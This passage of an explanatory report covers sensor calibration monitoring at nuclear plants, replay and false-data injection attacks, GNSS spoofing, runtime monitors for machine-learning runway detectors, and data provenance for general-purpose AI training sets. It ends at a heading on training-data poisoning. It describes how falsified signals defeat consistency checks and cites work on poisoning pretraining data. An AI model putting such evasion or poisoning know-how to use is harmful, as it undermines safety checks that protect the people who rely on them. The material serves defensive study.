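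EPRI examined about 6,700 calibration records for 1,139 instruments at 18 American plants and found that transmitters were as likely to drift down as up and did not tend to drift together as a group. A later study for owners of pressurised water reactors used more than 20,000 records from 41 reactors and also found that drift was typically random. But the NRC pointed out that staff had been calibrating those transmitters frequently, so the records could not show what happens when they go unadjusted for much longer than ten years.

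AMS first argued that no transmitter needed calibration unless monitoring flagged it. In response to the NRC's questions, it added a "backstop", the longest period a group of transmitters may run before a technician must calibrate at least one of them. That calibration also restores a link to a measurement standard. British regulators had approved an eight-year backstop for Sizewell B in 2006, and AMS suggested that experience since then could justify 16 years.

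AMS calculates a separate backstop for each group from the plant's own records. It first estimates the probability that all n transmitters will need adjustment in the same direction at the same check:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Each p is the fraction of past checks at which staff adjusted that transmitter. AMS then assumes that this probability grows with the square root of time, which gives

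backstop = usual interval × (Pmax / P)²,

where Pmax is the highest probability that the plant will accept. In one group of three, staff had adjusted the transmitters at 6, 5 and 4 of 12 checks, so P is about 0.0173. With a usual interval of 18 months and a Pmax of 5 percent, the backstop is about 150 months, or 12.5 years. The plant may not use a figure longer than the period its records cover.

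Multiplying the fractions assumes that the transmitters drift independently, which is the point in dispute. If 5 percent of adjustments instead had a cause that affected the whole group, P would roughly double and the backstop would fall from 12.5 years to about three. For one group of containment pressure transmitters, the formula gives 2.4 million years, and only the cap reduces this to 19.5 years.

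The backstop also applies to the group, not to each transmitter. If staff rotate through three transmitters and calibrate one every 12.5 years, a transmitter that is never flagged could go 37.5 years without a hands-on check. The formula is stricter where drift was common in the past. In AMS's examples from two American reactors, 10 of 40 groups get no extension beyond the usual interval, including all eight that measure water level in the steam generators.

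A learned model could in principle catch shared drift by comparing pressure with other quantities, but spillover limits this too. With signals scaled as in the earlier example, if four redundant ones drift from 2 to 3 while two unrelated ones stay at 2, kernel regression estimates 2.73 for all six. The four faulty sensors then appear only 0.27 too high, while the two healthy ones appear 0.73 too low.

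### Adoption at American reactors

An approved topical report does not change any plant's licence, so each operator has to apply for an amendment. According to AMS, Units 1 and 2 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia were the first reactors approved to use the method. In an undated update, AMS counts approvals for six reactors and applications for 11 more.

Florida Power & Light's *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01* (2025) proposes the change for seven reactors at four sites, including transmitters that feed their shutdown systems. Staff would have to calibrate any transmitter that the software had flagged or had not monitored during the cycle, and any due under a backstop, no later than the next refuelling outage. Other surveillance tests would continue and could still put a faulty channel out of service sooner. Seabrook and St. Lucie, which had used routine calibration to justify dropping response-time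 testing, would use noise analysis as the justification instead.

The operator of Callaway in Missouri applied in April 2026 to revise the plant's technical specifications (NRC, *Callaway, Unit 1, Application To Revise Technical Specifications*, 2026). Monitoring calibration while the reactor runs appeals to operators because it reduces work during outages, when a plant earns nothing. AMS, which sells the service, estimates that a typical pressurised water reactor with four coolant loops would avoid about 100 calibrations per cycle.

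Florida Power & Light's request specifies simple averaging and parity space. Using a learned model to decide which of the transmitters in the request can skip calibration would require separate NRC approval.

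## Detecting falsified sensor signals

Calibration monitoring detects faulty transmitters because their readings differ from those of healthy ones. Someone who falsifies readings can defeat it by making them agree with one another.

Suppose two pipes carrying 40 and 60 kg of water per second join into one carrying 100. Engineers can check the three flow meters, m₁, m₂ and m₃, with the residual

r = m₁ + m₂ − m₃,

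which should stay near zero. If the first meter fails and reads 50, the residual jumps to 10. If an attacker adds 10 to both the first and third readings, the residual is 50 + 60 − 110 = 0. Random faults rarely match like this, so a check designed for random faults can ignore the possibility.

An attacker can add invented values to a sensor signal, which is called false-data injection. A replay attack instead substitutes a recording of earlier genuine readings, which already agree with one another and contain realistic noise. *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) points out that a replay attack requires access to the system but no prior knowledge of how it works. It gives the example of Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that replayed normal data to a nuclear facility's monitoring system during an attack.

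Standard residual tests can fail completely against replay attacks. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that, for a linear system, one such test's performance during a replay approaches its performance with no attack over time.

### What authentication can prove

An instrument can authenticate a reading by attaching a code calculated from the reading and a secret key. The receiver uses a key to check the code and rejects the message if the code doesn't match the reading. Unlike a checksum, the code also guards against deliberate tampering, because an attacker without the secret key can't calculate a valid one. An attacker could still resend an old message with its valid code, so the instrument must also include a counter or time stamp in the data it authenticates. The receiver can then reject message 5,001 as stale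 if it arrives after message 5,250.

Authentication protects data only after the instrument has attached the code. The vane on the Lion Air 737 could have attached a valid code to every reading and still been wrong by 21 degrees. Many plant transmitters send an analogue current, which cannot carry a code, so if the current were altered before it reached the converter, the false reading would still receive a valid code. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (2014) describes one partial remedy, a chip that detects changes in the wiring itself. The IAEA began testing the chip in 2013 for places where the agency has to use analogue cameras.

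### Instruments that inspectors leave behind

Nuclear safeguards inspectors verify that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Many of their instruments run unattended inside the inspected facilities, so inspectors cannot assume that people there won't tamper with them. The IAEA describes a network of more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Its newer cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings and use three layers of cryptographic protection.

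Baldwin (2015), in *Data Authentication for the Nondestructive Assay of Spent Fuel*, considers an instrument that would measure used reactor fuel before a facility seals it for disposal. This would probably be the last chance to measure each fuel assembly. A digital signature could show that the data came from the instrument and had not changed since. Inspectors would also need to know that the instrument had measured the right assembly under the reported conditions. Baldwin relies on calibration and instrument diagnostics to show that the measurement itself is correct.

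Falsified signals are harder to detect when an inspectorate shares the instrument with the plant operator or another inspectorate. If everyone used the same secret key, anyone able to check a reading could also forge one. Baldwin therefore calls for public-key cryptography, in which one private key signs the data and separate public keys verify it. Ideally, the instrument generates the keys itself so nobody handles the private one. *The IAEA's Universal Instrument Token* (Schwier, 2014) describes storing such keys on certified, tamper-protected devices.

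Baldwin also rejects "These are the numbers I was expecting" as a reason to accept a result. Most anomaly detectors accept data on that basis, so a recording of normal operation can pass.

### The Purdue reactor studies

Authentication cannot help once an attacker controls the equipment that signs the data. Engineers can then look for conflicts between the false readings and other signals. Researchers at Purdue University tested this method with recordings from PUR-1, a research reactor with fully digital controls and a maximum power of 10 kilowatts.

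Dahm and colleagues simulated an attack in which the display shows a shutdown while the reactor stays at high power. They trained a neural network on normal operation to use eight signals to predict the neutron count, a measure of reactor power, five seconds ahead. Their software raises an alarm if the average prediction error over either the last 5 or the last 60 seconds exceeds a limit. The shorter window catches sudden changes, and the longer one catches small, persistent errors.

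The software correctly classified 93 percent of the seconds in the attack records. A program that never raised an alarm would have scored 66 percent, because the published figures imply that about a third of the seconds were falsified. The software wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of normal seconds, but it detected only 81 percent of the falsified ones. Most of the misses came at the start of an attack, before the false shutdown began.

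The researchers also wrote rules based on the reactor's physics. One compares the measured rate of change in the neutron count, N, with the rate implied by successive counts:

implied rate = 100 × (N now − N one second ago) / (1 + N one second ago).

If the count falls from 10,000 to 9,700, the implied rate is about −3 percent per second. If the rate channel still reads zero, the difference exceeds the permitted 2 percentage points. The software classifies the data as falsified after two such results in a row.

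When the researchers falsified only the count, every flagged second broke this rule. When they also falsified the rate to match, no flagged second broke it, and only about a quarter broke a rule that power should not swing while the control rods are still. When they falsified the rod positions as well, 94 percent of flagged seconds broke a different rule, because the false positions did not match the signals that show whether each rod is moving, which the researchers had left unchanged.

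Vasili and colleagues studied the opposite deception, in which the reactor shuts down while the display shows steady power. They used nine signals, 47 records of full power cycles and 24 records of emergency shutdowns. Their model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the last ten seconds of data and then reconstructs them. Because it was trained only on normal data, it reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of signals poorly, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

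In six tests, the researchers replayed between one and six signals for 100 seconds. At the chosen threshold, the software scored 96 to 98 percent on the attack records and 97 percent on normal data. Each attack record lasted about 800 seconds, so if the score counts correctly classified seconds, a program that never raised an alarm would score about 87.5 percent. A slightly higher threshold cut the software's score for a single replayed signal to 88 percent, barely above the score of a program that never raised an alarm.

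The software also identifies which signals are false. It replaces parts of each signal with the behaviour expected during a shutdown and measures how much the reconstruction error changes. Averaging this effect over different combinations of the other signals gives a Shapley value, which estimates how much each signal contributes to the error. The method correctly marked 95 to 99 percent of each replayed signal's duration. It could not identify the signals in the first ten seconds or so, and it continued to mark them as false for about ten seconds after the attack ended.

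This works only if engineers know how the signals should behave during the event. The three rod-movement signals stayed genuine in every test, so the results do not show what would happen if an attacker replayed all nine signals.

### How many false alarms a plant can tolerate

A detector that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produces about 86 false alarms. At the replay detector's rate of about 3 percent, it would falsely flag roughly 2,600 seconds a day, although neighbouring seconds might form a single alarm.

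To limit false alarms to one a month, a detector that checks every second needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 2.6 million checks. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 7.8 million independent checks without a false alarm, or 90 days of normal data. Dahm and colleagues had 265,000 seconds of such data, or about three days.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on samples taken every 30 seconds. At that interval, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent gives about three false alarms a day, and checking less often would give fewer. Blakely set the limit at 0.1 percent before seeing any results, then measured how many falsified samples each detector caught.

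The tests used a simulated chemical plant with 53 signals and a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143. Blakely altered recordings from both in the same way, scaling each change to the signal's normal range. The table gives results for attacks at the second of four severity levels, where the altered signals don't trigger an ordinary limit alarm. Each figure is for the best detector of its type. The classical detectors use statistical methods, such as checking whether signals keep their usual correlations.

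| Attack | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Related signals moved together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Growing noise | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
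| Replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural detectors caught far less on the real plant, while the best classical ones maintained their scores except on flow oscillation. The classical scores are somewhat inflated because Blakely picked the best of four detectors for each attack. A plant that ran all four could get up to 12 false alarms a day instead of three. All the scores are percentages of samples, so a detector with a low score might still detect a long attack.

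Using more than one detector helps because each can miss a different kind of attack. One classical detector looks for changes between successive samples. It did no better than chance when the attack added a constant offset to a signal, and it ranked frozen sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones. Detectors that compare a signal's level with its normal value easily caught the frozen sensors.

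The detectors may do worse in real use than in these tests. The attacks did not adapt to the detectors, and Blakely tested on periods that were also in the training data. The two plants run different processes, so the study cannot show that simulation alone caused the gap. Both plants also ran almost entirely at steady state. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better in plants that change state often, but had no data to test this.

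The zeros for replay are consistent with the Purdue results. At Purdue, a recording of steady power conflicted with genuine signals from a shutdown, whereas in a plant that stays at steady state, an old recording looks much like the current signals. A replay may do little harm there until conditions change, but then the operators may need the true reading immediately.

### Test signals that expose a recording

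Engineers can distinguish live sensor readings from replayed recordings by adding a small random signal to a control input, such as a heater or valve command. This technique, called physical or dynamic watermarking, works because a recording contains the response to an earlier signal instead of the current one.

Suppose the software randomly raises or lowers a heater's power by a small fixed amount each second, written as w = +1 or −1. The measured temperature, y, changes by 0.05 °C in the same direction, but ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. No single reading reveals the response. Taking y as the difference from the normal temperature, the software can average the product of the two signals over n seconds:

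A = Σ wy / n

A should be about 0.05 for live data and about zero for a recording, because the recorded response is unrelated to the current w. After an hour, the random error in A has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √3,600, or about 0.008, so a threshold of 0.025 is three standard deviations from both values. If the fluctuations are independent, a check every hour gives about one false alarm a month and misses a replay about once in 700 checks.

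An hour may be too long to wait. Doubling the size of the test signal cuts the time to 15 minutes but also doubles the disturbance to the plant. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) offers a way to choose the size by calculating both the gain in detection and the loss in control performance. Its method adds the test signal to an existing controller without redesigning it.

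Watermarking works only for measurements that respond to the control input. Most methods also need equations for how the controlled system responds, which are hard to write for a camera image. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends watermarking to cameras by compressing the images into a smaller set of values with a neural network.

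An attacker who knew the test signal and could model the plant might calculate the correct response, so the signal has to stay secret. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes varying part of the control system over time, which makes the plant harder for an attacker to model.

### Counterfeit satellite-navigation signals

Aircraft in service regularly encounter false signals. Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals, and spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that give a wrong position or time. According to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), which represents airlines, reported jamming rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, and reported spoofing rose by 193 percent.

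Some of that increase could come from better reporting, but aircraft recordings also show a rise. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 39.9 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures do not measure spoofing well, because a spoofed receiver may continue to report a position. According to a presentation at an ICAO (2026) workshop, pilots report only 2.6 to 8.1 percent of events.

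Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) checks whether the satellite signals a receiver uses are consistent with each other. It offers limited protection against spoofing because a full set of counterfeit signals can be consistent with one false position. Some aircraft systems also compare the satellite position with other sensors, but Boeing (2026) notes that engineers designed these checks for signal failures and describes their effectiveness as "unquantified for spoofing".

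The obvious check on a satellite position is the inertial system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own motion. But many inertial systems use satellite positions to correct their drift, so a false one can make the inertial position wrong too. The FAA's guide to interference, as quoted by techntrek (2026), warns of "lingering effects" on the inertial position and the aircraft's clock. Of 397 transatlantic flights that were spoofed over the Black Sea, about 10 percent were still broadcasting the lowest grade of position integrity when they reached oceanic airspace, according to an analysis also presented at the ICAO workshop.

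Ground-based radio aids provide a more independent check. Distance-measuring equipment (DME) gives the aircraft's distance from a ground station. If the DME is accurate and reads 40 nautical miles, but the satellite position implies 46, the satellite position is wrong by at least 6 nautical miles. IATA also advises crews to check their position against inertial data, landmarks and air traffic control.

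Once they suspect spoofing, crews also have to keep the false position out of other systems. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* recommends disconnecting GPS from the flight management system and, where applicable, turning off the inertial system's hybrid mode. These steps do not protect the terrain-warning system, which may still use the false position. IATA warns that crews can then get a false order to pull up, or no warning when the aircraft is too low.

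In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen calls for keeping distance measuring equipment (DME) and other ground-based aids in service until robust alternatives are available. If countries close them sooner, airline crews will lose some of the few position sources that counterfeit satellite signals cannot affect.

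## Checking inputs at the moment a model uses them

A model may be unable to handle a genuine reading from a healthy sensor. If a model was trained only on images of snow-free runways and a camera takes a sharp picture of a snow-covered one, voting, calibration and authentication will not detect the problem. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the model's inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback.

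Much of the recent research concerns camera systems that detect runways. EASA's *Concept Paper* uses the Visual Landing System, from the Swiss company Daedalean, as a worked example. The system guides light aircraft to hard-surface runways by day, in weather clear enough to fly by eye, and its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. A neural network finds the runway in each image, a filter tracks it, and the system shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the intended glide path. Every output includes an uncertainty estimate and a validity flag.

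### Flags, age and range

Software can start with the simplest checks, dropping an input if its validity flag is off or its time stamp is too old. When an aircraft is approaching a runway at 35 metres per second, an image half a second old shows the runway from about 17 metres further back. That difference matters little three kilometres out but a great deal just before touchdown.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether each of the domain's parameters is within its permitted range. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built one for runway detection in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline. Its roll may not exceed 10 degrees either way. If a gust rolls the aircraft 14 degrees, the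 monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

Engineers can verify rules this simple as ordinary software, but the rules need data from other sensors. Here the monitor would take position from satellite navigation and attitude from inertial sensors, so a counterfeit satellite signal could make it accept an image it should reject. The researchers' ODD also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check that condition because their image files had no record of the weather.

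### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An image can pass every range check and still differ from the training data. Dario and colleagues' out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and number of edges. It compares each value with that property's distribution in the training images and rejects the image if any value lies in the extreme tails, for example the outermost 1 percent.

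This causes some false alarms by design. If the monitor rejected the lowest and highest 1 percent of values for each of the four properties, and the properties were independent, it would reject about 8 percent (1 − 0.98⁴) of images that were just like the training data.

A network may also handle an unfamiliar image correctly, or fail on a familiar one. The third monitor therefore examines the values in a late layer of the network. During training, it records these values for every runway the network located correctly and draws boxes around groups of similar values. In use, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

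Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, made this kind of check easier to inspect. They broke a network's internal values down into 512 recurring features, many of which correspond to things a person would recognise, such as runway edges or the horizon. Their monitor calculates

score = b + Σ βⱼaⱼ,

where aⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 otherwise. The starting value b cannot be positive and the weights βⱼ cannot be negative, so the monitor rejects an image unless it finds enough evidence to accept it. It needed only about 34 of the 512 features. Given one image with a runway and one without, it scored the first higher about 96 percent of the time. That was a fairly easy test, because the images it had to reject showed none of the runway's corners. A runway half hidden by fog would be harder to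 judge.

### What three monitors caught

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed its outline too inaccurately or reported a false one. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, and the other columns are percentages of all images.

| Monitors in use | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
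|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD ranges | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors roughly halved the number of wrong results that got through, but they also rejected images the network had handled correctly, amounting to nearly a third of all images. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the error rate was 17.7 percent. The monitors caught wrong results on 9.7 percent of all images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2 percent. The monitor of internal values was the most selective. The network was wrong on 38 percent of the images it rejected, compared with about 22 percent for each of the other two.

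This comparison is slightly unfair as a test of the ODD monitor, which is designed to enforce a boundary whether or not the network succeeds beyond it. Even so, the researchers conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too much of the time for safety-critical use.

The out-of-distribution monitor did better on deliberately damaged images, though not consistently. With medium defocus blur, the network was wrong on 42.1 percent of images, and the monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 percent, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. Frosted blur presumably barely changed the four properties.

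### Comparing the answer with a conventional calculation

A runway's true shape is known, so software can use conventional geometry to check a network's output. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted RAIM, the consistency check from satellite navigation, for this purpose. Their network estimates where the runway's four corners lie in the image and gives an uncertainty σ for each coordinate. Software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. It divides each residual, the difference between an estimated and a calculated coordinate, by that coordinate's σ and combines the results into T, the same total that RAIM uses.

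Four corners supply eight coordinates, and estimating position and orientation uses six, which leaves two spare. Six satellites also leave two spare measurements, so the probability that T exceeds a limit t by chance is again e^(−t/2). A limit of 13.8 would give one false alarm in 1,000 images.

The network sometimes placed the far end of the runway much too close. The researchers simulated this error by moving the far end 184 metres, and the resulting scores were clearly separate from the normal ones.

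Like RAIM, the method can miss errors that are consistent with each other. If all four corners are wrong in a way that perfectly fits a different aircraft position, T stays small. The method also depends on the network's own estimates of σ, which the researchers suggest increasing by about 20 percent. Without that correction, T would be 1.44 times as large as it should be, and a limit of 13.8 would produce about eight false alarms per 1,000 images instead of one. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating engineering work in critical industries, notes that such estimates get worse when the data shift, which is when an independent check is needed most.

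Collision avoidance allows a stricter comparison, because the correct answers already exist in a table. The table is too big for current avionics. Even a much-reduced version needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. A neural network can compress the table but makes some mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran every entry through the network and stored the correct answer in a second, smaller table wherever the network was wrong. The software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

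In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97 percent of entries and the small table corrected the rest, so the combined system matches the original at every grid point. This check alone does not show that they match between grid points. The method cannot work for camera images because no complete table of answers exists for them.

### Handing over to a simpler function

Rejecting an input is useful only if something else can do the model's job. In runtime assurance, a complex function does the normal work while a monitor checks it, and a simpler, verified function takes over if the monitor detects a problem. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers this arrangement for aircraft systems that contain complex functions.

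The monitor needs trusted inputs of its own. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns against placing it inside the complex function, where it might share that function's preprocessing. Engineers would then have to develop the whole function to the monitor's higher assurance level, or accept a monitor no more trustworthy than the function it checks. If shared preprocessing brightened a dark image, for example, a brightness check might pass the image.

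The handover must also happen early enough for the fallback to work. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a method that prepares the fallback in advance. At each step, the software simulates what the aircraft or machine would do next and stores a sequence of commands that would bring it back to safety. If the software cannot find a new sequence, it uses the stored one.

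A fallback that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the requirements for Auto GCAS, which pulls a military aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt it, and it must alert the pilot when it starts and stops.

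Returning control is harder, because the system may switch back and forth if the monitor hands control back as soon as one reading looks normal. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a switching policy that beat a hand-designed one in a flight simulator. The paper covered only permanent handovers and left returning control to future work.

### The emergency-braking system, from camera to pilot

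In the sign-detection system that Pai analyses, a forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a network looks for a "No Entry" sign in each preprocessed image. If the network finds the sign in at least 6 of 12 images, a controller warns the crew. The system can also brake automatically, although Pai's analysis covers only the warning. The target is to miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

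The system has little time to do this. At the maximum taxi speed of 15.4 metres per second, an aircraft travels 46 metres before braking if the pilot takes three seconds to react, and it needs another 20 metres to stop if it decelerates at 6 metres per second squared. The system has to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in at least 7 of 12 images is

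P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. With p at 10 percent, P is about 5 in 100,000, well within the target. A rate of 12.4 percent would use up the whole target, so Pai sets the limit at 10.

Consecutive images are nearly identical, however, so the misses are not independent. Pai acknowledges this and uses the formula only to set the requirement, which engineers must then verify with realistic image sequences. If low sun hides the sign in all 12 images once in 1,000 approaches, the system misses at least 1 sign in 1,000. That is five times the target, but the miss rate per image rises by only about 0.1 percentage points.

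Pai makes the surrounding system responsible for giving the network only inputs within its ODD. For instance, a monitor could turn off the validity flag when the sun dazzles the camera. The pilot is the fallback and should be looking for signs anyway, but needs to know when the system has stopped helping. If the flag turns off when the aircraft is less than 66 metres from the sign, a pilot who was relying on the warning and takes three seconds to react cannot stop in time.

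*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a different monitor for a related system. Two dissimilar networks examine each image, and the monitor sets the validity flag to FALSE unless both report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. To compare locations, the monitor divides the area where the two outlines overlap by the total area they cover, and the result must be at least 0.32. Two outlines of equal size, offset by half their width, score 0.33 and just pass. The researchers chose this loose limit to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time.

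This comparison protects against false detections but causes more missed signs, because both networks have to find the sign. If each network independently misses the sign in 10 percent of images, at least one will miss it in 19 percent. Under Pai's 6-of-12 rule, the system would then miss about 29 signs in 10,000, roughly 14 times the target. Accepting a detection from either network would reduce misses but cause more false alarms, which could be dangerous in a version of the system that brakes automatically.

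### What a monitor does to the error rate

Suppose a model is wrong once in 1,000 uses and a monitor catches 90 percent of its errors. The system then acts on a wrong answer once in 10,000 uses:

0.001 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0001.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets a similar target of one failure in 10,000 approaches for a level C runway detector.

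The calculation holds only if the monitor is equally likely to miss an error whatever caused it. Suppose that in testing, blur caused 90 of every 100 errors and unusual runway markings caused the other 10, and that the monitor caught all the blur errors and none of the others. It would catch 90 percent of errors in testing. At an airport where unusual markings caused every error, it would catch none, so if the model was still wrong once in 1,000 uses, the model and monitor together would also be wrong once in 1,000 uses.

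The fallback can also fail. If the monitor also rejects 5 percent of correct answers, and the fallback fails once in every 1,000 times it is used, the fallback adds about 5 failures per 100,000 uses of the system, raising the total from 10 to 15. Tightening the monitor may catch more of the model's errors, but it also makes the system use the fallback more often.

### The dispute over certification credit

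A monitor earns certification credit if the regulator accepts it in place of some of the evidence the network would otherwise need. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that two level D networks and a monitor can together form a level C system. They examined 23 objectives from aviation's software guidelines, met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the networks rather than the final code, and justified the other 5 by the system's architecture. Those 5 include tracing the design to requirements and measuring test coverage, objectives that neural networks cannot meet in the usual way.

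EASA has been less willing to give this kind of credit. Its concept paper does not let applicants reduce the assurance level of individual items within an AI/ML constituent, the part of a system that contains the learned model. The FAA has published no such rule for neural networks, and the system guidelines it recognises, ARP4754, allow lower levels for individual items where the architecture justifies them. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) point out in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that neither the draft industry standard nor EASA's guidance covers failure conditions more severe than major. Christensen and colleagues cite a review which found that no single method, including runtime monitoring, is sufficient at every level of criticality.

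The two-network design shows why regulators might hesitate. Dmitriev and colleagues used different simulators, programming languages and developers for the two networks, which should reduce shared errors. But they applied the same data requirements to both, including the same three airports, so both networks could misread a sign that looks different at another airport. The overlap limit does not rule this out, because they chose it to keep the system available.

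Credit seems easiest to justify for monitors that engineers can verify as conventional software and feed with data from separate sensors, such as an ODD range check. A learned monitor needs much the same evidence as the model it checks. In the collision-avoidance design, engineers don't need to estimate a probability at the grid points, because they can check each one against the original table.

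For the most critical functions, testing alone could not justify the credit given to a monitor. To turn a model that is wrong once in 1,000 uses into a system that is wrong once in a billion, the monitor could miss no more than one error in a million. To demonstrate that with 95 percent confidence, the monitor would have to catch about three million independent errors without missing one, and the model would need about three billion uses to produce them. Engineers could test much faster by creating errors artificially, but the result would apply only to the kinds of error they created.

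## Applying data provenance rules to general-purpose AI

Engineers can check a runway detector's images against a stated range of conditions because they chose those conditions first and collected data to match. Developers of general-purpose models usually start by gathering as much text and as many images as they can, then train a model and leave customers to find uses for it.

Dolma 3, a training set from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented example. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that about 97 percent of its documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 0.067 percent come from Wikipedia. An aviation supplier working under DO-200B agrees on requirements at each handover and can check a runway's position against a survey. Dolma 3's curators have no such agreement with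 the people who wrote the pages, and they can't check most sentences on the web against anything comparable to a survey.

### Grading data that has no single use

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) offers a way to compare the two cases because it applies to data in any industry. The club, a professional network for safety engineers, published version 4.0 in February. The guidance lists 24 properties that data may need, such as accuracy, traceability and timeliness, and explains that a hazard typically arises when data lose one of them. Anyone claiming conformance must also analyse what malicious data could make the system do.

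The club defines integrity more broadly than aviation does. It requires data to be "correct, true and unaltered", so a coordinate that a surveyor got wrong would fail. Integrity in this sense is closer to what a chatbot user wants, but much harder to demonstrate.

A team finds hazards by combining each property with guidewords, such as "partial loss" or "too late", and asking what could go wrong. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) set out the guidewords in version 3.7 and describes the process in version 4.0 as "substantially the same". The table applies six combinations to Dolma 3. Its hazards are illustrations and do not come from the club.

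| Property | Guideword | What could go wrong | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Partial loss | A stranger has added false text to some pages | Only by recognising the text |
| Completeness | Insufficient | The English-language filter removes useful pages | Yes, by counting what it removes |
| Traceability | Partial loss | The record gives a page's address but not its author | Rarely |
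| Timeliness | Partial loss | The site corrected the page after the crawl | Yes, by visiting the page again |
| Fidelity | Incorrect | The page describes a machine wrongly | Only with an expert or the machine |
| Disposability | Too late | Curators delete a page after a model has learned from it | Yes, but deleting it does not change the model |

The team then gives each risk a data safety assurance level from 0 to 4, based on its severity and likelihood. The level sets how rigorous the evidence must be. Likelihood depends on how directly bad data would lead to an accident, how much the system relies on the data, and how easily someone could prevent, detect or correct an error. The club uses the lowest likelihood that any of these factors supports, provided that the safeguard behind it is in place.

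Suppose a model trained on Dolma 3 tells aircraft mechanics how tightly to fasten a bolt. A wrong figure could cause a crash, so the severity is catastrophic. Errors in the data are nearly impossible to prevent, which suggests a high likelihood, but other staff check some of the work, which supports a medium rating. Catastrophic severity and medium likelihood give level 4. If the same model writes advertisements, the worst effect is minor and the level is 0 or 1.

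Dolma 3 therefore has no single level. Aviation suppliers can keep different grades of data apart, but training blends all the data into one set of weights. Treating the whole web as level 4 is impractical, so the realistic alternative is to reassess the model for each demanding use. Similarly, the club's sixth principle requires the other principles to hold when someone reuses or repurposes a system.

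The club's 2025 edition lists 13 general measures for reducing data risks, including recording how far each source can be trusted and how the test data were obtained. It highly recommends three of the measures at level 1 and all 13 at level 4. Its more detailed tables of techniques cover only five of the club's more than 20 categories of data, and machine-learning data is not one of the five.

### How little bad data it takes

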